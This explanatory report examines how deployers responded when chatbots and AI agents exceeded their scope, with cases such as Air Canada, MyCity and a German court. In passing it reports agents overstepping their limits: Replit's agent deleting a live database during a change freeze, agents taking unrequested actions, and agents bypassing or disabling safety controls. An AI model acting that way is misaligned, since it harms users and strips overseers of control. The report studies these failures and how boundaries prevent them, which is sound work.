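# How deployers responded after chatbots and agents exceeded their scope

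## Kinds of response, and how to tell a boundary from a notice

Companies and public bodies run chatbots that answer customers, and AI agents that write code, send email and change files on someone's behalf. When one of these systems says or does something its operator never intended, the operator can apologise, refund the customer, add a warning, rewrite the system's instructions, remove some of its permissions, or switch it off. Some of these responses make the system unable to do the same thing again, while others leave it able to and change only what users know or who pays.

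The deployer has to decide how to respond. It is the organisation that puts an AI system to use and is responsible for it in operation, whoever built the model. The organisation that built the model is the developer. One organisation often has both roles. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures, and found this overlap in almost 45% of them. An airline that puts another company's language model on its website is only a deployer. A third organisation, the infrastructure provider, supplies the servers, databases or hosting that the system acts on. The provider hardly matters when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, but it can matter more than the model when an agent deletes something, because the provider decides what a stored credential permits and how long deleted data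 stays recoverable.

A system's scope is what its deployer meant it to say or do, whether or not anything enforced that limit. Air Canada's website chatbot exceeded its scope when it told a customer, against the airline's policy, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, a case that Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) trace in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* The software company Replit's coding agent exceeded its scope when it deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a boundary violation as an agent reaching or acting beyond what users understood they had delegated. Their definition depends on what the user understood, not what the deployer intended. The two can differ with a customer service chatbot, since a customer has little reason to doubt that an airline's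 own website can promise him a refund.

Exceeding scope often looks like helpfulness. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the day's goals. These included an unrequested phone call to the airport and a look at the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegated work, lists 498 cases (7.5% of its collection) of an agent doing more than the task covered and 276 (4.2%) of an agent taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. Cases in which the agent bypassed or disabled a safety or security control were much rarer, at 88 (1.3%).

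### The responses

A deployer who cannot fix the model can still change how the agent is set up. Wang and colleagues coded 695 incidents and concluded that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on that setup as well as on the model.

The deployer can change nothing because it believes the error was rare or the user's own fault. It can put up a notice, which is text addressed to users, such as a disclaimer that answers may be wrong or a label saying that a reply came from AI. It can pay compensation after the harm, as a refund, a credit or damages. These three responses leave the system as it was. The opposite extreme is withdrawal, which means switching off the system or the AI part of it.

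The responses in between try to change what the system does while keeping it running. An instruction is a limit stated to the model in words, such as a line in a chatbot's prompt telling it never to offer refunds. An enforced boundary is a limit outside the model that holds even if the model tries to cross it. Examples are a separate database that the agent cannot reach, or a token (a stored credential that lets software act on a service) that permits reading but not deleting. Human approval requires a person to agree before the system, or someone using it, takes a given action. A recovery measure, such as a backup or a delay before deletion takes effect, lets someone undo the act but does not prevent it.

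A boundary, unlike a notice, still works if the model disregards its prompt and the user never reads the disclaimer. A read-only token would still block a deletion in that case, while the disclaimer and the prompt instruction would have no effect. Human approval can be either kind. It is a boundary if the software won't run a command until somebody clicks, but only an instruction if the prompt tells the agent to ask first. Even enforced approval depends on the person who clicks, and Wang and colleagues point to older research in which people whose job was to check an automated recommendation came to accept it without real scrutiny.

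Instructions greatly reduced overreach in some experiments. Qu (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless tasks and counted how often they did more than the user had asked. On Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the rate was 0.0% when the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised and 17.1% when Qu removed that declaration. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), no agent proposed an out-of-scope command once the researchers had added a statement of scope. But they derived those statements from the benchmark's reference answers, which guaranteed that the statements were complete, whereas a real deployer writes the rules before knowing what will go wrong. Qu also distrusts the 0.0%, arguing that an agent given a declaration checks its actions against the text instead of working out the limits for itself.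 The software around the model made a larger difference in Qu's study. Frameworks that let the agent carry on produced out-of-scope actions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, and the one that asks before continuing produced them in 0.2% to 4.5%.

### Four questions

The name of a response settles very little. "We have updated the chatbot" could mean a new sentence in the prompt or a block in the code. Four questions get further:

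1. Can the system still do it? This concerns what the system is able to do, whatever the deployer now wants from it.
2. What would stop it? The answer may be a permission, a person, the model's own compliance, or nothing.
3. Who bears the loss if it recurs? It may be the deployer, the customer, or somebody who never used the system.
4. Has anyone checked that the change works? An announcement is not a test, and a filter can be in place and still leak.

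A deployer shifts responsibility to users when it leaves the system able to repeat the act and makes users check for it, avoid it or bear the loss. The clearest example is adding a disclaimer to a chatbot without changing anything else.

An example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a shop's chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a month, and in 0.5% of them it promises an $80 refund that the shop's policy does not allow. That makes 50 unauthorised promises a month, worth $4,000 in total. The table shows the next 10,000 conversations after each response. All its figures are made up, including the assumptions in the first column.

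| Response | Unauthorised promises | Loss from them | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | $4,000 | The customers, unless the shop honours the promises |
| Disclaimer; 10 of the 50 customers check with staff first | 50 | $3,200 | The other 40 customers |
| Refund policy; 30 of the 50 customers claim | 50 | $4,000 | The shop $2,400, the customers $1,600 |
| Limit in code that misses one promise in ten | 5 | $400 | The customers, unless the shop also refunds them |
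| Withdrawal; staff take over at $4 a conversation | 0 | $0 | Nobody, but the shop spends $40,000 on staff |

The disclaimer leaves the number of promises at 50. It saves $800 because ten people did some work, but it puts the same work on all 10,000 customers, since none of them can tell whether the answer they got is a bad one. It also protects the shop only if a court or tribunal lets the shop rely on it. The refund policy doesn't reduce the number of promises either, but it puts most of the cost on the shop, which is the only party able to repair the chatbot and now saves money with every promise it prevents.

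The limit in code is the only response in the table that reduces the number of wrong refund promises and keeps the chatbot. It might check every refund offer against the order system and hold back any offer without a match. The shop can learn only by testing whether the check misses one wrong promise in ten or one in two, and the check will probably hold back some correct offers too. Withdrawal needs no such test, but in this example it costs ten times the loss it prevents, so a shop that considers only its own finances has a good reason to keep a chatbot it knows is faulty. The table leaves out instructions because their effect is unknown until someone measures it, and recovery measures because the shop cannot roll back a promise on which a customer has already spent money. For a deleted database, however, a good backup may be more useful than any other response on the list.

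### How often anyone records a response

Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 incident entries from three public repositories: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, and the AIAAIC repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. They used one news article per entry and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, list the actions reported in each article as taken after the incident. The model found no such actions in 2,803 articles, and a formatting error removed nine more entries. The model then classified the remaining 6,893 entries, giving each up to five labels.

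The labels began as MIT's taxonomy of risk mitigations, which draws on 13 published frameworks. Such frameworks describe what a careful organisation might plan, so they have little room for court orders and none for corporate denials. Popchanovska and colleagues therefore added four categories: corrective and restrictive actions, such as disabling a feature; legal, regulatory and enforcement actions; financial, economic and market controls, which include refunds and settlements; and avoidance and denial. They also added two subcategories to the existing categories, one for investigating incidents and one for training and support, and named the result the AI Risk Response Taxonomy.

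Together, the additions account for 36.9% of the labels in the AI Incident Database, 37.1% in AIAAIC and 41.9% in the OECD monitor. Incident investigation, the most common label, makes up a good part of that. Without the two extra subcategories, the four new categories account for about 21%, 25% and 29%. If we count entries instead of labels, a restriction appears in 19.5% to 25.2% of the classified entries, depending on the repository, legal or regulatory action in 33.5% to 44.6%, a financial or market measure in 12.6% to 15.8%, and denial in 3.3% to 4.4%.

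Two people labelled 300 of the entries without seeing the model's choices. The model agreed with each of them somewhat better than they agreed with each other, so the model's labels are about as consistent as human ones. However, the model and the two people had only the names of the subcategories, not the definitions, so the test shows only that they understood the names in much the same way.

Popchanovska and colleagues warn that a reported response may not have happened, let alone worked. An announced plan gets the same label as a finished change. The restriction category also covers more than restrictions. One of its examples is OpenAI's decision to change how ChatGPT answers personal questions and to add reminders to take breaks, and those reminders are notices. In another entry, six of the eight "actions" that the model extracted were tips for users, such as checking a website's address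 before trusting it. Deployers could therefore add enforced boundaries far less often than the figure of roughly a fifth to a quarter suggests, and nobody seems to have counted how often they do.

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, did a similar count of 1,060 AIAAIC incidents, including those with no response. The party responsible made a public statement in 51% of them. Technical changes to the system followed in 10.6%, compensation in 6.1%, and the permanent or long-term end of a product or feature in 4.4%. A language model also did most of this coding and matched human labels on actions 87% of the time, so the smaller shares are approximate. However, the gap between public statements and actual changes is much too wide to be explained by coding errors.

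In 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database began to tag official responses from developers and deployers, hoping that companies would explain what had gone wrong. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports across 48 of the 962 incidents. They judged that only 5 met the database's own definition of a response. The others recorded what victims, parents or legislators had said, or quoted spokespeople whom journalists had pressed for comment. These spokespeople often blamed a supplier or the user. The few official statements promised to learn from the incident but didn't say what the company would do differently, so they don't answer the fourth question.

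Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that organisations get more substantive responses than individual users do. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay sent racist messages to the public, but opened an official investigation within a month when the injured party was an organisation. Clear responsibility did not seem to make a response more likely, since incidents with one company as both developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a tagged response. The researchers found no response at all where businesses had deployed a large technology company's language model. These patterns are only suggestive, because they come from 48 incidents and some comparisons rest on a single pair of cases. They are consistent with the example of the invented shop, where fifty people with $80 each at stake have little power to make the company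 respond.

Records are even thinner for agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source for *The Agent Incident Registry*, merged duplicates and kept 487 records, each with a supporting quotation. For 390 of these, the sources have no information on how any control performed, and all 487 lack usable information on which tools the agent could reach. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, write that "controls that hold are seldom reported". This is surely right, because a deletion blocked by a token's permissions doesn't make the news.

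That omission makes it easy to misread the registry as strong evidence for human approval. Among generative systems that acted on their own initiative, real harm occurred in 8% of the records where a person had to approve the action and in 54% of those where the agent was fully autonomous. Kumar and colleagues do not attribute the difference to autonomy, because only 25 of these records involved human approval, and 23 of those are weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated, with no victim. The other two came from actual use, and both involved harm.

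Most of these collections depend on what somebody chose to publish. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a series of filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as its cause and keep a record of it. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and its editors must judge it to be within scope. Slow harms to people without lawyers, in languages the editors do not read, mostly fail to pass these filters, whereas a shocking reply from an American chatbot passes easily if it spreads online and draws a company statement. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

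Newspapers report lawsuits, fines and settlements but not an engineer narrowing a permission, so the counts probably overstate court cases and payments and understate repairs. Popchanovska and colleagues also used only the first article linked to each incident, which cannot include a fix the deployer makes a month later. An entry with no recorded response may therefore omit a good repair, and even three response labels don't guarantee that the deployer made one.

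The law does little to make deployers' repairs public. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, the European Union's AI Act required providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of the most powerful general models, to report serious incidents, but did not require the authorities to publish the reports. California's rules cover a handful of frontier developers and apply to catastrophic-scale events, security breaches and losses of control. A shop whose chatbot wrongly promises refunds would normally fall outside both sets of rules. The public learns about a deployer's repairs mostly from tribunal rulings, the company's own posts, and the occasional reporter who tries the system again.

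## Air Canada: paying after a tribunal order

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and he went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. He asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. According to the part of the reply reproduced in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), customers who "need to travel immediately or have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where Air Canada stated that the policy did not apply to requests made after travel.

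Moffatt also telephoned the airline that day. An employee told him that each flight would cost about $380 at the reduced rate (sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that they discussed applying for that rate afterwards. He bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. On 17 November he applied for the reduction.

The airline refused Moffatt's refund request. In February 2023 he emailed a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, and three days later an employee admitted that the reply contained "misleading words". The employee pointed out the link to the correct page and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline also offered a $200 goodwill coupon, which Moffatt said he did not accept.

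Moffatt took his $880 claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small disputes. He represented himself, an employee represented Air Canada, and tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing. Rivers used $380 as the reduced fare for each flight and added the taxes and charges that Moffatt would have paid anyway.

| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Total the tribunal used |
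|---|---|---|---|
| What Moffatt paid | $794.98 | $845.38 | $1,630.36 |
| What he should have paid | $474.23 | $505.25 | $979.48 |

The tribunal awarded Moffatt the difference, $650.88, as damages. Its calculation contains two small addition errors. The two tickets actually add up to $1,640.36, and the parts of the reduced fare to Toronto ($380, $62.12 and $22.11) add up to $464.23. By the tribunal's method, Moffatt should have received $20 more. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees brought the order to $812.02, which Air Canada had 14 days to pay. The airline said it would comply, according to CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability* (2024).

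### How the claim succeeded and the defences failed

Moffatt had not named a legal basis for his claim. Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which a customer can bring when a seller carelessly gives out wrong information. The customer has to show five things, each of them more likely than not:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care. Rivers found that it did, because Air Canada was selling a service and Moffatt was a consumer.
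2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. Air Canada's own webpage contradicted the chatbot, and its employee had already conceded the point.
3. The company was negligent in making it. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.
4. The customer reasonably relied on it. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
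5. The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute had he known he would pay full fare.

The finding of negligence is the least supported part of the decision. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and the Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman regrets that the decision contains so little about why the airline was careless. A company that described its chatbot's training and testing could have argued that the answer was wrong but that the company had not been negligent. Another deployer with better records might therefore win on similar facts.

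Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its site. The policy was one click away. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

The defence that made the case famous is partly Rivers's paraphrase. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the website. Retellings, including the Museum of Failure's *Air Canada Chatbot*, present the separate-entity claim as the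 airline's own words.

The airline also relied on its tariff, the contract terms that govern its tickets, but did not give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence, and he did not decide whether a tariff term could have protected it. Air Canada lacked evidence on two smaller points as well. It denied Moffatt's account of the $380 fare but offered no other figure, so Rivers assumed that its records would not have helped it. It also could not show that Moffatt had accepted the coupon it wanted to deduct.

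### What happened to the chatbot

The only change on record is an intended one, described in the note of February 2023, a year before the ruling. The tribunal ordered only a payment. It can in some cases order a party to do something or stop doing something, but Moffatt had asked for money.

Two accounts suggest that Air Canada later withdrew the chatbot. Patrice (2024) wrote in *Airline Said It's Not Responsible For Terrible Advice* in February that the airline had "seemingly suspended" its AI efforts. The Museum of Failure says the chatbot quietly disappeared from the website in April 2024. The dates don't match, and the word "seemingly" suggests that Patrice was guessing. Withdrawal is plausible, but any link to the ruling is an inference, since the airline may have just been replacing an old product.

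An Air Canada spokesperson said the chatbot was "developed before generative AI capabilities" became available, National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* reported. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* raises the possibility that it gave scripted replies to keywords, and that the script was wrong or out of date. If so, the airline could have fixed the error by editing one sentence, but until then every customer who triggered that script would have received the same wrong answer. Nobody outside the airline seems to know whether it made the edit, or whether other passengers lost money in the same way.

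### Paying without an order

Other companies have paid without a ruling. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, voluntarily refunded a customer, while Choice Home Warranty, a New Jersey company, first refused and then paid after a reporter intervened. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* describes the case of Robert Brown, a Utah customer whose air conditioner was failing. In the company's chat window, he turned down an offer that would have cost him $1,800 and asked for the maximum payout of $3,000. The chatbot accepted his request, and he later received messages assuring him that the payment was under way.

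When no money came, Brown called and learned that he had been chatting with an AI system. An employee told him that the system had been running for about a week and was "miscommunicating to people". Choice Home Warranty would not pay. Katie Hass, director of Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, told KSL that "the chatbot did it" would not excuse deceptive practices in the state, though her division did not investigate. After KSL's reporter contacted the company, it told Brown it would honour the offer, and he received a check. The company never commented to KSL, so the public does not know whether its chatbot can still agree to payouts.

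Brown might have had a harder time than Moffatt before the Canadian tribunal. Moffatt had bought two tickets because of what he read. Brown had apparently not yet bought a new air conditioner, so he had lost little by relying on the chatbot, and he would have needed to show that the chat amounted to a binding agreement. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post on a Syracuse University law journal's website, discusses one way to do this, the doctrine of apparent authority. Under it, a business is bound by a representative's deal if the business allowed the representative to appear, to a reasonable outsider, able to make it. The business can lose much more this way, because the customer gets what the chatbot promised and not just the money he lost. The post cites an anonymous account from February 2026 of a British business whose chatbot invented an 80% discount, after which the customer placed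 an order of more than £8,000.

BMW Toronto honoured its chatbot's offer in 2026 but also announced a restriction. The chatbot had offered a customer $27,162.79 for his car, and a sales consultant then cut the offer to 20,000 Canadian dollars. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports that the dealership restored the original figure after CBC News called. According to the Miami Herald, the sales manager said the chatbot had mistaken the customer's remaining loan balance for the car's buy-back value, and that only human employees would handle such transactions in future. This would prevent a repeat if software stops the chatbot from quoting prices, but if it is only a rule for staff, the chatbot may well give the next customer another bad quote.

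### Whether a company can disclaim what its chatbot says

Sookman points out that Air Canada does not appear to have relied on any website terms disclaiming liability for the chatbot, so the case did not test a disclaimer. Two German courts came closer to testing one in 2026.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled on 12 May against Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, had sued because Aesthetify's website chatbot called the company's two managing directors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They are doctors but have no specialist qualification, and two of the three titles the chatbot gave them do not exist. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that its source material contained no such error, and that users know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' correct profiles anyway.

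The court rejected these arguments. Aesthetify had put the chatbot into operation and could limit its answers, so the court treated the false statements as the company's own commercial conduct, not a third party's. The judges knew of no general rule that consumers distrust chatbots, and they thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. They added that a company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected its customers to distrust it.

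Aesthetify's response is better documented than Air Canada's. It switched the chatbot off as soon as the association complained. Before bringing it back, Aesthetify added a prompt instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that removed the word from the chatbot's output. The filter enforces a boundary, but a narrow one. It would not catch the same false claim in different words, and it could block a true statement about a doctor who holds the title. The court accepted that the chatbot could no longer make the disputed claims.

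The judges held this repair against the company, reasoning that if Aesthetify could fix the chatbot so easily after the complaint, it had control over the answers and could have fixed them before launch. The repair also did not remove the legal risk of repetition. Under German law, removing that risk normally requires a signed undertaking to pay a penalty for any further breach, which Aesthetify had refused to give. The court banned the false titles, with fines of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and awarded the association €260 for its warning letter.

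In June 2026, a regional court in Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google over false claims about two local publishers in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, as Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* reports. Google relied on a disclaimer, which Boyd (2026), in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, quotes as "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses". According to Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, the court was not persuaded that users could check for themselves and found the disclaimer insufficient. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also reports that the court found it insufficient. Google said it would appeal.

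The notice addressed readers, but the publishers were harmed because those readers saw false claims about them. A warning to readers could not count as the publishers' consent. In Hamm, the claimant was an association that wanted a practice stopped, and Aesthetify relied on what users supposedly know about AI, not on a warning it had given them. None of these decisions settles whether a customer who sees a clear warning, relies on the chatbot anyway and loses money can get it back, which is the question that matters most to a shop or an airline.

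Such a customer could lose, because negligent misrepresentation requires reasonable reliance. Sookman asked in National Magazine whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI system that you know to be unreliable. If it is not, even a label saying "AI" helps the deployer a little. The customer could cite Rivers's point that people should not have to check one part of a company's website against another, and the Hamm court's remark about why companies install chatbots. A specific warning, such as "this chatbot cannot approve refunds", would probably protect a company better than a general warning that answers may be wrong, because it tells the customer exactly what not to rely on. McMillan recommends disclaimers but cautions that they may not fully protect a company, and it is safest to assume the same of the disclaimer that New York City attached to its chatbot.

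None of these rulings binds courts widely. The Canadian one comes from a small-claims tribunal, which is not a court, as Business Law Today notes, and a lawyer writing for Pinsent Masons thinks its effect is limited to that case. The Hamm court is much more senior, but its judgment was not yet final in June 2026. Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) notes that the judgment concerns unfair competition law and that the judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The Munich injunction is temporary. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable decision in the United States.

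The rejection of the "machine did it" defence nevertheless looks fairly secure, because it is older than chatbots. Sookman cites an American appeals court that held an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had issued. California wrote a similar principle into statute in 2025 with AB 316, which bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. DLA Piper adds that defendants may still bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. Comparative fault leaves room to argue that a customer ignored a warning, so the statute does not settle how much protection disclaimers give either.

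### What a payment changes

The award made Air Canada bear Moffatt's loss, but it did not limit what the chatbot could tell later passengers. It also gave the airline only a weak financial reason to correct the chatbot, because a company that pays only the customers who persist bears a fraction of the loss its chatbot causes. Moffatt recovered his money because he had kept a screenshot and pursued the claim for almost 15 months, and most people who lose a few hundred dollars will not do that.

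The publicity probably hurt Air Canada more than paying the $812.02 did. McMillan concluded that companies in this position should strongly consider settling out of court. That is sensible advice for a company, but a quiet settlement avoids the publicity without fixing the chatbot. The Hamm order gives a stronger reason to keep the problem fixed, because the court can impose fines if the false claim returns, even if no patient has lost money or sued.

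## New York City's MyCity chatbot: kept online with a stronger disclaimer

New York City's MyCity chatbot, on a government website, misstated the law to business owners asking how to comply with it, whereas Air Canada's chatbot misstated one airline's refund policy. After journalists reported MyCity's errors in March 2024, the city strengthened the disclaimer and kept the chatbot online for another 22 months.

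Mayor Eric Adams presented the chatbot on 16 October 2023, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's transcript, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023). The city built it for people who ran a business or wanted to start one. It used Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's business web pages. When reporters asked what it had cost, the city's chief technology officer, Matthew Fraser, promised to follow up. Entrepreneur's *New York's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong* (2024) later cited an ABC report that the city had spent $600,000 on the chatbot's foundations. At a council hearing in September 2024, transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024), Fraser said his staff maintained the chatbot and the city was paying for the vendor's licences.

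Adams told the audience that AI becomes dangerous when it can search the whole internet, with all its misinformation. He said the city had limited the chatbot to pages it knew to be accurate, so users would get "accurate and correct information". But this limit did not prevent two kinds of error that Zhou Yu, a computer scientist at Columbia University, described in Brick Underground's *We asked NYC's chatbot our real estate questions* (2024). Such a system can match a question to the wrong content, or it can find the right content and add something invented.

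### Wrong answers about the law

The Markup, a nonprofit technology newsroom, tested the chatbot and published the results on 29 March 2024 with two local newsrooms, THE CITY and Documented. Its article *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* describes ordinary questions that an employer, shopkeeper or landlord might ask, such as whether landlords must accept Section 8 vouchers, federal subsidies that help low-income tenants pay rent. A reporter once got the correct answer, but when ten staff members separately asked the same question, the chatbot wrongly told all ten that landlords did not have to accept the vouchers.

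The table compares the chatbot's main errors with the law and with the results of tests over the following two weeks. The minimum wage answer comes from Allen's Reuters report, *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*. The later results come from Entrepreneur, Brick Underground and StateScoop's *After giving wrong answers, NYC chatbot to stay online for testing*.

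| Question | The chatbot's answer | The law | Later test, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives | 11 April: the chatbot replied that it did not know |
| May employers take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No, though some may count tips towards the minimum wage | 3 April: still wrong |
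| May shops and restaurants refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law of 2020 | 5 April: still wrong |
| What is the minimum wage? | $15 an hour | $16 an hour from 2024 | 5 April: still wrong |

The chatbot also told The Markup that no rules required employers to inform staff of schedule changes, and that funeral homes could conceal their prices. When Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC, tested the chatbot, it said that locking out a tenant was legal and that rents had no upper limit. In fact, a landlord cannot lock out anyone who has lived in a home for 30 days, and many of the city's apartments are rent-stabilised. *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) reports that when the Associated Press tested the chatbot on 3 April, it suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment,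 and that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten as long as it told the customers.

### The disclaimer before and after

Before the investigation, the chatbot's page carried a small warning that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The same page described the chatbot as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". The page also suggested checking answers against the links the chatbot provided, but many answers had no links.

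Within days the city had rewritten the page. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* found that the page now described the chatbot more prominently as "a beta product" whose responses could be "inaccurate or incomplete". It told users to "always double-check" the information and not to "use its responses as legal or professional advice". The new version made the errors sound milder, no longer calling them harmful, but gave users much stricter instructions.

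They are also hard to reconcile with the chatbot's purpose. The city had announced it as a resource on "compliance with codes and regulations" and on avoiding fines. Whether an employer may keep tips is a legal question, so an answer that shouldn't be treated as legal advice is of little use to an employer who has to decide. At the launch, the city's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, had promised owners that they would "never have to waste time ever again going page to page", but the new disclaimer sent them back to those pages. Andrew Rigie, who heads an association of restaurants and bars, told Reuters that having to ask his lawyers whether an answer was correct "defeats the purpose".

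The chatbot's replies also contradicted the disclaimer. When The Markup asked whether it could use the chatbot for professional business advice, the chatbot answered yes. The city had put the warning on the page but either had not given the model the same limit or had done so without effect. A later version required visitors to accept the chatbot's limitations before asking questions, which made the warning harder to miss but did not affect the answers.

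### The case for keeping it online

Adams defended the chatbot at a press conference on 2 April. He admitted it was "wrong in some areas", said he had given the investigation to his team so they could fix the problems, and argued that new technology has to leave the laboratory before anyone can "iron out the kinks". His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to MapQuest, an early online map service that made bad mistakes at first and improved with use. A spokesperson for the technology office said the chatbot had already given thousands of people timely, accurate answers. That point deserves some weight because switching the chatbot off would remove its correct answers along with the wrong ones.

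Black thought that if the city could not make the chatbot accurate, it should take the chatbot down. Rebecca Williams of the American Civil Liberties Union called leaving it online "inexcusable". Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, called Adams's approach "reckless and irresponsible". Jevin West of the University of Washington said that people place a different level of trust in government, which makes its mistakes more dangerous.

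Learning from use is a good way to discover how people phrase their questions, but it is a poor way to find errors such as a wrong minimum wage, because users often can't tell that an answer is wrong. A landlord who reads that he may turn away voucher holders sees nothing wrong and has no reason to fill in the feedback form. The people who found the chatbot's errors were mostly journalists, a housing lawyer and others who already knew the law. The city employs many people who also know the law, and they could have asked the same questions before the launch.

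The city also had options between leaving the chatbot as it was and removing it. The chief information officer of Los Angeles told the Associated Press that the city's chatbots had closely curated content and did not use large language models. Staff can correct a wrong answer in such a chatbot directly, as Air Canada may have been able to do. New York could have used fixed answers for common legal questions and the model for everything else.

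### What later tests found

On 4 April, the technology office said it expected to "significantly mitigate inaccurate answers" as soon as the following week, according to a longer copy of the Reuters story in the 21st Century Chronicle. When Entrepreneur tested the chatbot the next day, some of the answers that The Markup had reported as wrong were now correct. The answers about cash and the minimum wage were still wrong, and the chatbot also misstated a new rule on displaying credit card surcharges. The correct answers are weak evidence of a fix, because the chatbot could answer the same question differently each time. The Markup's reporter had received a correct answer about vouchers before anyone announced a fix.

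Brick Underground, a property website, tested the chatbot on 11 April. The chatbot now replied that it did not know whether landlords had to accept vouchers. Of ten general questions about what landlords must provide, it answered two correctly and one partly incorrectly, giving the minimum night-time temperature as 55°F when the law requires 62°F. It mostly declined to answer the others, saying in one case that its knowledge was limited to content about opening or operating a business.

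The city had therefore changed something besides the disclaimer. The Markup also concluded that the city had improved some answers and appeared to have limited the questions the chatbot would take. Nobody outside the city seems to know whether it enforced this limit, such as with a filter on questions, or only gave the chatbot an instruction. The replies about heat and hot water show that the city did not block housing as a topic.

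Refusing to say whether landlords must accept vouchers is safer than giving false advice, but the correct answer is short. Fabien Levy, a deputy mayor, had defended the chatbot by saying that it was only for business questions. That doesn't explain the refusal, because this is a business question for a landlord. In March 2025, the city widened the chatbot's scope by adding content from 311, its general information service.

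The most thorough outside check was the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025), which describes the chatbot as still unreliable. Many of the report's published examples are refusals. The chatbot told users that it had no information on trash collection, business licences or cash assistance, all of which it should have covered. When the auditors asked twice whether a restaurant could leave its trash five feet from the property line, the chatbot first said it had no information and then gave a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response.

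The technology office said the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the office had divided by the number of prompts recorded with a response, not by the number of questions users asked. When calculated from questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August. If they asked half of these in August, between 80 and 170 questions did not get an accurate answer that month. At the city's figure of 95%, the number would be about 55.

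The two sides also argued over user feedback. Of the 70 people who pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in those two months, 50 pressed thumbs-down. The Comptroller reported this as 71% dissatisfaction, while the technology office preferred to count negative feedback as a share of all the chatbot's responses, which gave about 2%. Neither figure is a good measure of accuracy, because annoyed users are probably more likely to press a button, and users who believe a false answer have no reason to complain.

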